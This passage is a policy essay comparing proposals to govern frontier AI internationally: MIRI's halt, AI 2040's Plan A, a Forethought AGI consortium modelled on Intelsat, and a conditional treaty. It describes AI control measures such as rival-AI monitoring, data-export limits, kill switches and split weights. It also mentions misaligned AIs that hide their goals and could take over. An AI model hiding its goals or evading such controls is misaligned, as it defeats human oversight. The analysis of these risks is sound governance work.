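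AI companies hope to shorten any pause by having AI do much of the alignment research, which aims to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The MIRI paper describes this as a gamble. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, stronger ones may be untrustworthy, and people might not be able to tell whether the answers were right. The paper concedes that a five-year pause might reduce the risk considerably, but says it might also be too short.

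MIRI accepts that governments won't adopt the whole agreement at once. It describes a path in which the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, start tracking the chips within their borders and fund verification research. Next, they open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other before major training runs. They then test inspection methods together and negotiate binding limits, and other countries join.

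Supporters of small first steps would recognise much of the early part of this list, and the US–China incident channel is a partial version of one item. The two sides disagree about how much time there is. If MIRI is right about how quickly chips and algorithms improve, each year spent on the early stages makes the last stage harder to enforce.

### The slower route: AI 2040

The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in disaster. On 9 July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, which sets out year by year a plan for avoiding such a disaster, called "Plan A". The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast, and assumes that the American government chooses wisely while other governments behave realistically. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take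 "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of one year.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a Japanese consultant's guide to the AI 2040 scenario, describes a turning point in 2029, when an American president proposes a joint slowdown. China accepts because it fears social upheaval and what the United States might do with superintelligence. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents are the first to declare them. Within a year, the two governments account for every company holding more than about 2,800. All new training stops, but existing models stay available to customers. Each government installs devices in the other's data centres to check that nobody is training a new model there. By the end of the year, most of the world has joined a "Consortium".

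Training would resume in 2030, and companies would have to publish nearly everything about how they train models, though conversations with customers would stay private. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director and a former OpenAI researcher, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that this would let rivals and outside experts spot dangerous methods or hidden loyalties. It would also let other companies catch up, which Kokotajlo welcomes because he doesn't want a few chief executives, or one president, to control the most capable AI.

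Model weights would remain secret. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the scenario's warning that a hidden project with the weights of an expert-level model might need only two months to reach superintelligence.

From 2030 to 2035, the Consortium lets AI improve under a ceiling that the United States and China raise together. It then pauses development when AI matches or exceeds top human experts in every field. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's writing, explains why the pause comes at this level. Companies could keep such AIs in secure data centres, have AIs from rival companies watch them, and limit outgoing data so tightly that copying out the weights would take decades. Alexander doesn't think these precautions would contain a superintelligence. The pause gives researchers time to use the expert-level AIs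 for alignment work while people can still contain them.

In the story, regulators allow a cautious advance to superintelligence in 2040, once researchers are confident that the best systems are aligned. Governments first give aligned AIs final authority over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people still decide ordinary policy. Alexander says the date is for narrative convenience and that the AIs should wait until 2100 if they need to. But the handover is meant to last, and people would eventually lose the ability to shut everything down.

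The authors don't expect governments to follow the plan. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the odds of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Hamamoto cites a supplement in which five of the authors put the odds at 3–15%, and all five consider a nearly unrestrained race the most likely outcome, at 25–50%. Eli Lifland, one of the five, estimates that Plan A would have a 72% chance of preventing misaligned AI from taking over, compared with 25% for the race.

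Estimates of success vary widely. Lifland gives Plan A a 42% chance of leading to a "great future", allowing for different ways of carrying it out. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by another co-author, puts the chance at 95% if governments execute a ten-year version well, 50% for a crude compute cap of the same length, and 20% for no slowdown. These are personal guesses, but they show how much the authors' case depends on governments running a very complicated system competently.

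### Can a slowdown be reversed?

Plan A allows the world's stock of chips to grow enormously during the slowdown. It argues that extra compute is safer than better algorithms because inspectors can guard a data centre, while an algorithm can leak. Developers could also use the extra compute to make up for the inefficiency of safer methods. For example, if governments banned models that reason in a form people can't read, developers could recover some of the lost ability with larger training runs.

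If the deal then collapsed, everyone would resume the race with far more chips. The scenario's figures imply about 280 million H100-equivalents in 2029 and 60 billion in 2034, a roughly two-hundredfold increase. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this buildup to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with flammable structures. Progress that would have been fast in 2029 could be too fast to control by 2034.

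Under a proposal called "mutually assured compute destruction", China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, American and Canadian forces could quickly seize the Chinese sites, so China would destroy its chips before losing them. The United States would have the same incentive in Mongolia. Each country would keep a smaller reserve at home, in proportion to the balance of power before the deal. A September 2026 summary of the plan, which Hamamoto describes, calls for self-destruct switches on data centres.

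Self-destruct switches might work if the deal ended suddenly, but agreements often decay slowly, and the switches handle that kind of failure worst. A government might start refusing inspections one site at a time, without ever giving its rival a clear reason to send troops or blow up its own chips. *Five counterintuitive insights* cites an estimate of about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or degrade significantly within ten years.

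Destroying chips wouldn't erase knowledge. Under Plan A, researchers could discover powerful new algorithms as long as they published them, and the Consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that a country that left could adopt all the banned methods almost at once. The proposed response is to slow algorithmic progress and rely more on compute, which would reduce this risk but couldn't return the world to its 2029 level of knowledge.

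A simpler option is to build fewer chips. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, someone from Lightcone, which helped with the scenario, suggested tightly restricting the compute supply and letting algorithms improve slowly. They thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Restricting supply would leave less hardware to destroy if the deal failed, but also less compute for safety research and for safer, less efficient methods.

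Open research has drawbacks too. The co-author estimates that it would let covert projects use 38% of all progress, compared with 7% if auditors worked in isolation and sent almost nothing out. By the same estimate, it would give the wider world 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions, compared with none. Companies would also have less reason to pay for safety research that competitors could copy, so the authors propose large public subsidies. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a staff member at METR, a group that evaluates AI, argues that openness could help people learn which methods are frightening and stop using them.

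Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, objected more generally that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replied that the plan does the opposite, because it relies on regulators learning as they go. That is a fair reply for the years after 2030, when the Consortium would adjust its rules in response to what researchers found. Krier's criticism is stronger for 2029, when governments would have to agree on declarations, inspections and a worldwide training pause within a single year.

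### How the two designs differ

| | MIRI draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier training | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP, with narrow exceptions | Paused in 2029, resumed in 2030, capped at expert level from 2035 |
| Research | Illegal or supervised if it advances towards superintelligence | Mostly legal, but public; the Consortium can ban the use of a method |
| Compute | Monitored, with possible limits on production | Monitored, and allowed to grow |
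| Duration | Until the danger has passed, possibly decades | Until about 2040, or longer if alignment remains unsolved |
| Who decides | The US and China jointly, with a veto each | Each country regulates its own companies, under jointly agreed limits |

Plan A describes a halt, which it calls Plan S, as a serious alternative to its own proposal and possibly a better one. It argues that the choice depends on how long a deal would last and on whether more capable AI would help researchers make AI safe. A lasting deal favours a halt, according to the paper, but if the deal is likely to fail, the parties should use the time they have to learn as much as possible.

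The 50% estimate counts heavily against a long halt, because at a constant rate of failure, a deal with an even chance of surviving ten years would have only one chance in eight of surviving 30. History is less discouraging. The first of the American–Russian START treaties, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, dates from 1991, and the last expired in 2026, though Alexander cites them as a warning that agreements end. The Iran nuclear deal supports his argument better, because the United States left it after three years.

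History provides less evidence about whether expert-level AI would make good alignment research possible. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone might need more than a decade, but that a billion fast and honest AI researchers could perhaps solve the problem in a few years. Ensuring their honesty is the difficult part, because an AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needed to. Such an AI would be a poor choice to design its successor. Plan A proposes monitoring these AIs closely and trusting them with important work only gradually. The MIRI authors doubt that anyone could be confident enough in the results.

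The two groups also disagree about whether scientists should be free to share ideas. One critic in the discussion of *AI 2040* wanted legal penalties for spreading AI discoveries, because someone might publish a method that produced superintelligence on modest hardware. One of the plan's authors replied that such a ban would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to it if political support appeared and governments could limit the harm. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials supervised each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the dangerous method despite the ban, and either could use it secretly. MIRI's research controls face the same problem, since officials from the participating countries would review the restricted work.

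A change in hardware could undermine both plans. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog predicted that analogue computing, which uses physical processes directly instead of simulating them digitally, would become vastly more efficient and start to spread around 2030–35. The forecast is speculative, but both plans depend on dangerous AI needing large, recognisable data centres. The MIRI draft addresses this more directly by restricting research into more efficient AI chips, but a government outside the agreement could continue that research.

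### Lost benefits, and who gains from a slowdown

Better AI could speed up medicine, science and economic growth, so a halt would sacrifice real benefits. The MIRI researchers accept this loss because they think the risk of extinction justifies it. Their agreement would preserve today's models and allow specialised systems, even some above the main training limit, but it would rule out more capable general-purpose AI for as long as the halt lasted. A halt lasting decades looks much less attractive to someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a thousand, especially if better AI could save many lives in the meantime.

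Plan A gives up less. "We're not exactly de-growthers", Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and a dividend paid to every adult replaces lost wages. James Pethokoukis, of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, called such growth close to science fantasy, according to Hamamoto. The figures are probably the least reliable part of the plan, but the case for slowing down depends on expert-level AI bringing most of the benefits people want from superintelligence at much lower risk, rather than on 50% growth. Alexander concedes that if AI is on course to produce only a few useful inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything.

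He also concludes that a delay should last decades at most, because while alignment research reduces the danger from AI, the danger from nuclear war, pandemics and other threats that AI might help with continues to accumulate. MIRI's halt could still fit within that limit.

American critics can object that China would gain most from either agreement. MIRI's proposal lists the loss of America's lead among its costs. But the draft agreement would also preserve part of that lead, since American companies could keep selling their existing models while Chinese developers couldn't train larger ones to catch up. Beijing might consider that unfair, particularly if the agreement took effect soon after a strong American release.

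Plan A would deliberately end the American lead. Alexander says a forced tie would suit China because it is losing the race. But to make the bargain acceptable in Washington, the plan would give the United States 35% of the world's compute and robots, China 20% and all other countries 45%. It is hard to say whether Beijing would accept a smaller share than Washington for a decade, but it might prefer this to an American superintelligence.

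Kokotajlo's main reply to the American objection is that superintelligence would endanger the country that built it. Kokotajlo thinks AI is more likely than not to turn on its owners under current conditions, which nuclear weapons almost never do. A president or company that controlled a superintelligence could also use it against domestic opponents, a purpose for which a nuclear arsenal is poorly suited. An official who shares these fears has a reason to slow down even if China gains ground, but one who thinks American companies can control their systems will focus mainly on China's gains.

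Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should restrain its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects an American slowdown to slow Chinese developers too, since they draw partly on American work. In August 2026, the project suggested several ways to begin, according to Hamamoto. One would require companies to use perhaps 70% of their compute for serving outside customers and 25% for safety work that others can inspect. Another would let them automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

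These measures would test the objection about China with a smaller sacrifice than a treaty would require. If Chinese progress slowed too, the United States would have given up less than critics fear. If not, it could lift the restrictions without having to destroy any data centres.

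## The view that states should found a provisional regime now and settle it later

The MIRI draft and Plan A both require governments to accept strict limits on training at the outset. Supporters of a provisional regime care more about getting an institution started. Most of them want a group of states to agree quickly on who governs, how they vote and when the terms expire, and to negotiate a permanent agreement once they know more about the technology. Supporters want to act soon because they expect bargaining power to shift, perhaps within months.

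### Why act before anyone has won

The argument comes mainly from William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, and his colleague Rose Hadshar. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) considers the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which MacAskill defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project's board would decide which rules the AI follows. If AGI then sped up research so much that superintelligence soon followed (an "intelligence explosion"), the project could automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very fast and stop anyone else from catching up. It would in effect be a world government, and it would share power only if it chose to.

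They don't claim this will happen. That depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how far the project can get without outside suppliers. But if it is at all likely, states should bargain beforehand, while other countries still have something to withhold. The Dutch government can now threaten to stop exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, but the threat would mean little to a project that already had all the chips it needed. The likely leader also has something to fear today, since it can't be sure of winning and rivals might steal its model weights or attack its data centres.

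This reasoning is less persuasive to a government that is confident of winning. An American official who expects the country's current lead of a few months to grow could reasonably prefer to wait.

MacAskill and Hadshar also think a private developer is the least likely to become a world government, because its home government could take it over by force. They expect that government to step in, and worry that it would then set up a project hastily and without other countries. If it didn't step in, control of the AI might fall to a chief executive, or to a few large shareholders under rules that weren't designed for political power. They would therefore prefer to have several governments in charge from the start, rather than a company or a single government.

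A calculation supports the preference for several democracies over one. If each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and four leaders would all have to conspire to do it, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes that each leader's intentions are independent of the others'. A reader of the essay, Ebenezer Dukakis, objected that voters in different democracies increasingly divide along the same lines, so their governments could fail together. Another reader doubted that elected officials would resist a chance to seize so much power so quickly, and wanted AI to be trained on many small computers instead.

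Nobody knows how to design a good government for a world with superintelligence, so MacAskill and Hadshar want the first arrangement to have a fixed term. They would also fix each country's votes in advance, because if votes followed population, a country could gain power by adding people, including digital ones. They admit that fixed votes would become unfair as populations changed, which is another reason to make the arrangement temporary.

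### Intelsat, 1961–2001

MacAskill's preferred model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts its history. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked aides how the United States could win the space race. The country was behind overall but ahead in communications satellites, so in May Kennedy announced plans for a global satellite system in the same speech in which he proposed the moon landing. Officials hoped the system would spread American influence in developing countries.

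They also wanted to keep AT&T from owning the system. The company, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, had told regulators in 1960 that it planned its own satellite system. It favoured medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky and require many satellites and expensive ground stations, and most of its traffic was with Europe. The government wanted geostationary satellites, which stay over one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations that poor countries and soldiers could use. In August 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with a mandate to build the global system with other countries, and AT&T became one of its many shareholders. Telephone and telegraph carriers held half of the shares and chose six of the 15 directors, public shareholders chose six, and the president appointed three.

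Washington kept the negotiations small. It avoided the United Nations because it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to demand one vote each. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The governments opened an interim agreement for signature on 20 August 1964, two years after Congress acted. Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

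### One vote under the 1964 rules

Members paid for the system in proportion to their quotas, which also set their votes. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the original quotas as 61 out of 100 for the United States, 8.4 for Britain, 6.1 each for France and West Germany, and 8.5 for Canada, Australia and Japan combined. The European members together had 30.5.

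The governing committee tried to act unanimously and usually succeeded. When it failed, a simple majority decided ordinary matters, so the United States could pass them alone. On 14 subjects, such as budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's by at least 12.5, which meant 73.5 votes in 1964. For some of these decisions, the margin fell to 8.5 after 60 days without agreement, lowering the requirement to 69.5.

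Suppose the Americans wanted a particular satellite for the global system and every European member opposed it. With Canada, Australia and Japan, the Americans would have exactly 69.5 votes, too few to win on the first day but enough after the 60 days. If Britain joined them, they could win at once.

| Votes in favour | Total | Passes at first (73.5)? | Passes after 60 days (69.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
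| US, Canada, Australia, Japan | 69.5 | No | Yes |
| US, Canada, Australia, Japan, Britain | 77.9 | Yes | Yes |
| US, Britain | 69.4 | No | No |
| US, France, West Germany | 73.2 | No | Yes |
| Everyone except the US | 39.0 | No | No |

The United States therefore had a permanent veto, while a united Europe could permanently block only decisions outside the 60-day rule, such as the charges for using the satellites. As membership grew, existing members' quotas shrank in proportion, but the agreement limited new members to a combined 17%, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6%. At that limit, Canada, Australia and Japan together would have had only about 7.1 votes, and the Americans would have needed another ally even after 60 days.

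### What the United States gave up for speed

The Americans promised to negotiate again in return for quick and favourable terms. The 1964 agreement required the committee to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the members aimed to have them in force a year later. The interim terms would continue until the permanent ones took effect, so the United States would lose nothing if the talks were delayed.

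*INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a US government position paper, proposed an assembly of members "of low key importance" and a continued role for COMSAT as manager, at least for a time. The first conference opened in February 1969. After a compromise proposal from Japan and Australia and a year of drafting, governments agreed on a text in May 1971. It took effect on 12 February 1973, three years late.

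The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) contains the new terms. Each country had one vote in the assembly, though on most policy the assembly could only make recommendations. The United States lost more power on the board, where no member could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much it used the satellites. A substantive decision needed either four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. The United States could block the first kind of majority alone, but it needed three other governors to block the second. COMSAT also lost management of the system, in a transition that ended in 1979.

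The 1971 text also allowed regional satellite systems under certain conditions, which the Americans had resisted. They still had leverage outside the voting rules because Europe had no rocket that could launch such satellites. Johnson's *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs*, sent to COMSAT's president in January 1971, explained that the United States would promise in advance to launch a European regional satellite only if two thirds of the assembly approved. Johnson saw "only the remotest possibility" of that majority if Washington objected. But Europe developed the Ariane rocket, which was ready in 1979, and opened a regional satellite system in the 1980s.

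Cowhey and Aronson's *The Great Satellite Shootout* describes how Orion, a small company with no satellites and no known customers, then led a challenge to Intelsat's dominance from March 1983. President Reagan permitted competition the following year, and undersea fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s. By 1995 Intelsat's own general counsel accepted in *INTELSAT* (Wear, 1995) that the industry no longer needed government patronage. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

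The United States had made a good bargain on the whole. It gave up its majority, COMSAT's management and the ban on regional rivals, but only after it had chosen the type of satellite and built the network. Forethought points out that both sides expected the American lead to shrink, which is why the Europeans valued a second negotiation and the Americans wanted to postpone it. The American lead in AI might grow instead. The United States would then have less reason to offer the same trade, and its allies would have less reason to trust it, since they would be weaker at the second negotiation than at the first.

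### An international project to build AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill adapts the Intelsat terms into a rough proposal, and expects many of its details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply parts of the chip industry. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and later superintelligence, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. It would own the resulting models.

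Members would stop frontier training outside the project. In the draft treaty, anyone in a member country would need the project's permission for a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, 50 times the compute used for GPT-4, and would have to accept checks that the model could not do much AI research by itself. Countries that stayed outside but obeyed the limit would receive a share of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

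This would end most of the control that a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI has now. The company could win the contract and continue the research, but governments would decide the AI's basic rules and when to deploy it or release its weights. MacAskill hopes that bigger training runs would still make the work attractive.

The United States would hold 52% of the project's equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale, including to companies, although only countries could vote. The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone, but major ones, such as deploying a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

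Suppose the United States wants to deploy a new model and its allies hesitate. Company shares carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23%, the American 52 points would make up 67.5% of the 77 points that carry votes. That is just over the two thirds needed, without a single ally. If every share counted in the total, the United States would need 14.7 more points, nearly everything the other founders have. Only the founders' rule would still stop it, since six of the nine founders would have to agree and any four could refuse. The draft treaty in the same document omits that rule, and under that version the United States could make even the largest decisions alone. MacAskill surely didn't intend this, and restoring the rule would fix it.

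Voting rules also do little good if one country can seize the machines. Half of the computing capacity would be in the United States, so MacAskill adds two physical safeguards against an American takeover. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, two thirds of whom would have to cooperate to unlock the weights. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches for the data centres.

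Encryption protects a model best while it is stored. To run the model, the chips need usable weights, so a country that took over a working data centre might already have what it needed. The kill switches would then matter more than the votes, and they would have to work against the government whose soldiers were guarding the building. If each leader can use a switch alone, a single country such as New Zealand can also shut the project down without a vote.

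These safeguards also have to protect the second negotiation. The draft treaty requires definitive arrangements within five years of the arrival of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Negotiators could then use AGI's advice, but by MacAskill and Hadshar's argument, the leader may no longer need to bargain by that point. The Europeans could wait for the American lead in satellites to shrink, but America's partners in an AGI project could not count on that. They would depend on the divided weights and the switches still working. A deadline before AGI would give them more bargaining power, but they would have to negotiate with less knowledge.

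MacAskill still expects the US government to see advantages in joining. Partners would guarantee supplies of chips and share the cost. He thinks the largest training run could cost a trillion dollars by 2030. Partners could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or to start their own AI project. MacAskill acknowledges that much of this sounds far-fetched in normal politics, but governments that believed AGI was close might behave very differently. His own doubts are about bureaucracy, the concentration of power, and whether well-regulated private development would be better.

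### A convention at the threshold

A companion plan from Forethought commits governments to much less in advance. The United States would promise to pause frontier development for one month when AI reached a defined threshold, and to hold an international convention during the pause. A panel of experts would decide when AI had reached the threshold, guided by measures of AI ability, investment and economic growth. Ideally, the threshold would come late enough that leaders took the danger seriously, but early enough that other countries' threats still mattered.

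Any country that also verifiably paused, including China, could send delegates. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital minds, and the protection of democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police. The United States would probably have the final say. Forethought compares this with the founding of the United Nations, whose charter American officials largely wrote. To hold the US government to its promise to pause, AI researchers could agree among themselves to stop work if it refused.

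The United States would lose only part of its lead over China in a one-month pause, and because the pause would apply to all American developers, none of them would gain on another. But a month is very short for such an agenda. Intelsat's first renegotiation conference lasted nearly four weeks in 1969, and delegates began by settling the agenda and rules of procedure. They took two more years to agree on a text, which covered only satellites. Forethought answers that most of the drafting could happen beforehand, as it often does for constitutions, that AI would help, and that governments could extend the pause.

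The proposal also depends heavily on the panel. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that experts might announce an explosion because AI had passed some benchmark, even though none was happening, or that governments might neglect steadily growing dangers while waiting for an explosion that never came. Forethought regards immediate regulation of each issue as the best alternative to the convention. It prefers the convention because leaders would understand the problems better by then, but it also hopes that planning one would encourage some of that regulation earlier.

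### A conditional treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty whose main duties apply only to models trained with compute above a set threshold. Public AI safety institutes, such as UK AISI, would choose and revise the threshold. They would test each model above it periodically during development, with access to the model's inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer pause.

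Although the treaty is called conditional, only its pause would depend on evidence of danger. Its audits would begin as soon as it took effect if it adopted any of the lowest thresholds from the earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review. Those thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and GPT-4 passed all of them in 2023.

The recommendations do not make clear how much evidence is required. The institutes should "be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But governments must order a pause only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. A model that left them unsure would fail the first test without triggering a pause. That could happen often, because UK AISI itself has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe.

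Another question is whose institute decides. Governments may let only their own officials examine a model so closely, in which case other countries would have to accept the results. China, for example, would have to trust an American verdict on an American model, and vice versa.

Under this treaty, companies would keep their models, chips and profits. They would lose only the power to continue training runs that the institutes considered too dangerous. The rules would also cover government and military projects. Some earlier proposals exempt an international laboratory from their limits, but Scholefield and colleagues do not, so MacAskill's project would have to pass the same audits as any other.

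### How far the comparison with satellites holds

Intelsat had one clear technical leader. The Soviet Union was years behind in communications satellites and had little need for an international system, because most of its long-distance traffic was domestic. In AI, China is months behind and has strong reasons to compete.

The American government also had much more control over its own companies then. Wasserman (1979), in *Satellite communications*, describes a contest between shifting alliances of government bodies and private firms, each trying to impose its own requirements on the technology. AT&T could design its own satellites, but it needed the government to launch them because the government controlled the rockets. From 1965, a presidential directive also prohibited launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat. Today private companies own nearly all the advanced AI chips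 and can already build the technology without the government's help. The government would need power over these companies before it could offer other states a share of an AGI project.

America's allies have more leverage in one respect than they had in the 1960s. The United States then needed their ground stations and their votes on radio frequencies, but none of their technology. It now depends on Taiwanese and Dutch companies for its chips. Forethought expects this to make a deal more attractive to Washington but slower to negotiate, since stronger partners can hold out for more.

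China is the hardest case. Intelsat eventually admitted it in August 1977, eight months after Taiwan left. MacAskill would keep Taiwan out of the founding group, partly so that China might join later, and would invite China to buy equity. But the founders would hold 67% of the shares, so even if China bought every share on sale, it could not block a major decision the founders agreed on. It would be helping to pay for a superintelligence under an American majority while giving up its own frontier training. If it refused, it would face a better-funded rival and a trade ban. MacAskill lists racing and conflict among the risks of leaving China out.

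The Soviet Union could stay out of Intelsat and run its own small system without endangering anyone. Scholefield and colleagues think the conditional treaty would fail without both the United States and China, so it could not leave China out in the same way. Intelsat was set up quickly partly because its talks excluded the main rival, and negotiators of the conditional treaty would not have that advantage.

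## The view that no such treaty is attainable or desirable

Some opponents of a treaty wouldn't want one even if Beijing would sign it. Others might welcome one but think that rivals could never agree on the terms, or could not check compliance without exposing their secrets. An election could bring in a government that wants a treaty without resolving these other objections. A few strategists add that states don't need a treaty because the threat of sabotage would restrain them.

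### National advantage

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not stifle the growth of something "bigger than the industrial revolution". According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he promised that the United States would watch AI closely through its own Department of Justice. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) quotes him saying that the people who now fear AI are the same ones who warned about global warming.

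The serious argument behind the rhetoric is that the leader in AI will set the terms for everyone else, so a treaty that slows the leader is a bad deal for it even if every party complies. On this view, the United States would be giving up a military and economic lead to guard against a danger that its president calls a "hoax". New India Abroad reported that Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, told a congressional committee that the defining question was who would control AI's industrial foundations and who would have to depend on them. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, he said the United States had to build the best technology, make it the global default and secure the supply chains behind it.

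A related argument is that nobody knows enough yet to write good rules. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has urged governments to regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm. Nvidia sells most of the chips that a training limit would affect, so Huang has a financial interest in the matter, but premature rules are a real problem. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes it as one half of the Collingridge dilemma. A government that regulates a technology early may misjudge the risks, while one that waits may find that the technology has spread to people who are harder to regulate. Huang's advice addresses only the problem of regulating too early. An interim agreement could ease both problems, because the parties can revise it as they learn, although whoever is ahead would still lose time.

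People can oppose a treaty without defending the companies' control over AI. In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked developers to slow down and give independent evaluators complete access. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Trump's reply that his administration already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. He objects to sharing that power with other countries.

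### The G20 and the Miami summit

The United States has used its G20 presidency to advance this position. Stan (2026) reported on 1 September, in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies, while Canada would argue for more attention to public trust and safety. Ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, agreed on a text the next day. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that the text told countries to avoid creating new regulators and that China and Russia had endorsed it.

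The adopted text, G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), is milder than that and contains no clause against new oversight bodies. Ministers agreed to use existing rules where they can, limit new regulation to gaps, and consider what people lose when useful technology arrives late. They called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". Washington got the emphasis it wanted, but the principles are not binding, and a government could later propose an international AI body without breaking any commitment it made in Chapel Hill.

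G20 leaders are due to adopt the principles formally at their summit on 14 and 15 December, at Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami. *G20 en Doral* (Menéndez) reports that the host government has left South Africa out. *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (Global Governance Media, 2026) lists innovation, including support for "super intelligence", as one of the summit's three themes. Members were still arguing over the leaders' declaration as of 4 December, but *Заключить контакт* (Bazanov and Kostina, 2026) reports that the dispute concerns trade rules and tariffs.

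The summit itself is therefore very unlikely to produce limits on frontier AI, but a meeting on the sidelines may matter more. RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump says Xi will attend. In July, Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) cited sources who thought Washington had hollowed out the agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two presidents. Trump and Xi could use a meeting there to define what counts as an incident for the channel they agreed on in September. Britain's presidency in 2027 may bring more, since Burnham, quoted by Borenstein, wants "a single set of global principles and standards".

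All this shows that the current American government doesn't want a treaty limiting AI. It is much weaker evidence that no American government could accept one, or even that this one never will. Ronald Reagan campaigned in 1980 against a nuclear arms treaty that his predecessor had signed, and called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983. In 1987 he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles. By then the Soviet Union had a new leader, who was willing to accept inspections on Soviet soil and destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans. Trump would presumably also look at a specific offer differently from a general call for regulation.

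China's position is less clear than Xi's speeches suggest. Roytburg notes that neither the United States nor China supported the September call by more than 20 countries for control of frontier models. China may have disliked the call's wording or who wrote it, but its absence makes it harder to blame the United States alone for the lack of a treaty.

### Bargaining over relative power

A president who took the danger seriously would still need terms that both countries could accept, and Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks Plan A does not offer them. Its open research and the time it gives Chinese companies to catch up might attract Beijing, but those are the terms Washington is most likely to refuse. If the agreement instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Friedman argues that better inspections cannot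 fix this, because they only let each side check whether the other is complying and do not make the terms more acceptable.

An example with invented numbers shows when fear of a common disaster can overcome the problem. Suppose American leaders expect to end up with 80% of the power that advanced AI brings if the race continues, while Chinese leaders expect to get 40%. They can't both be right, but rivals are often overconfident. Suppose also that the race might end in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, and that an agreement would remove this danger. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% should accept as little as 90% of the share it expects from racing. A deal is possible only if the two minimum shares add up to 100% or less.

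| Chance of catastrophe, as each government sees it | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Total | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0% | 80% | 40% | 120% | No |
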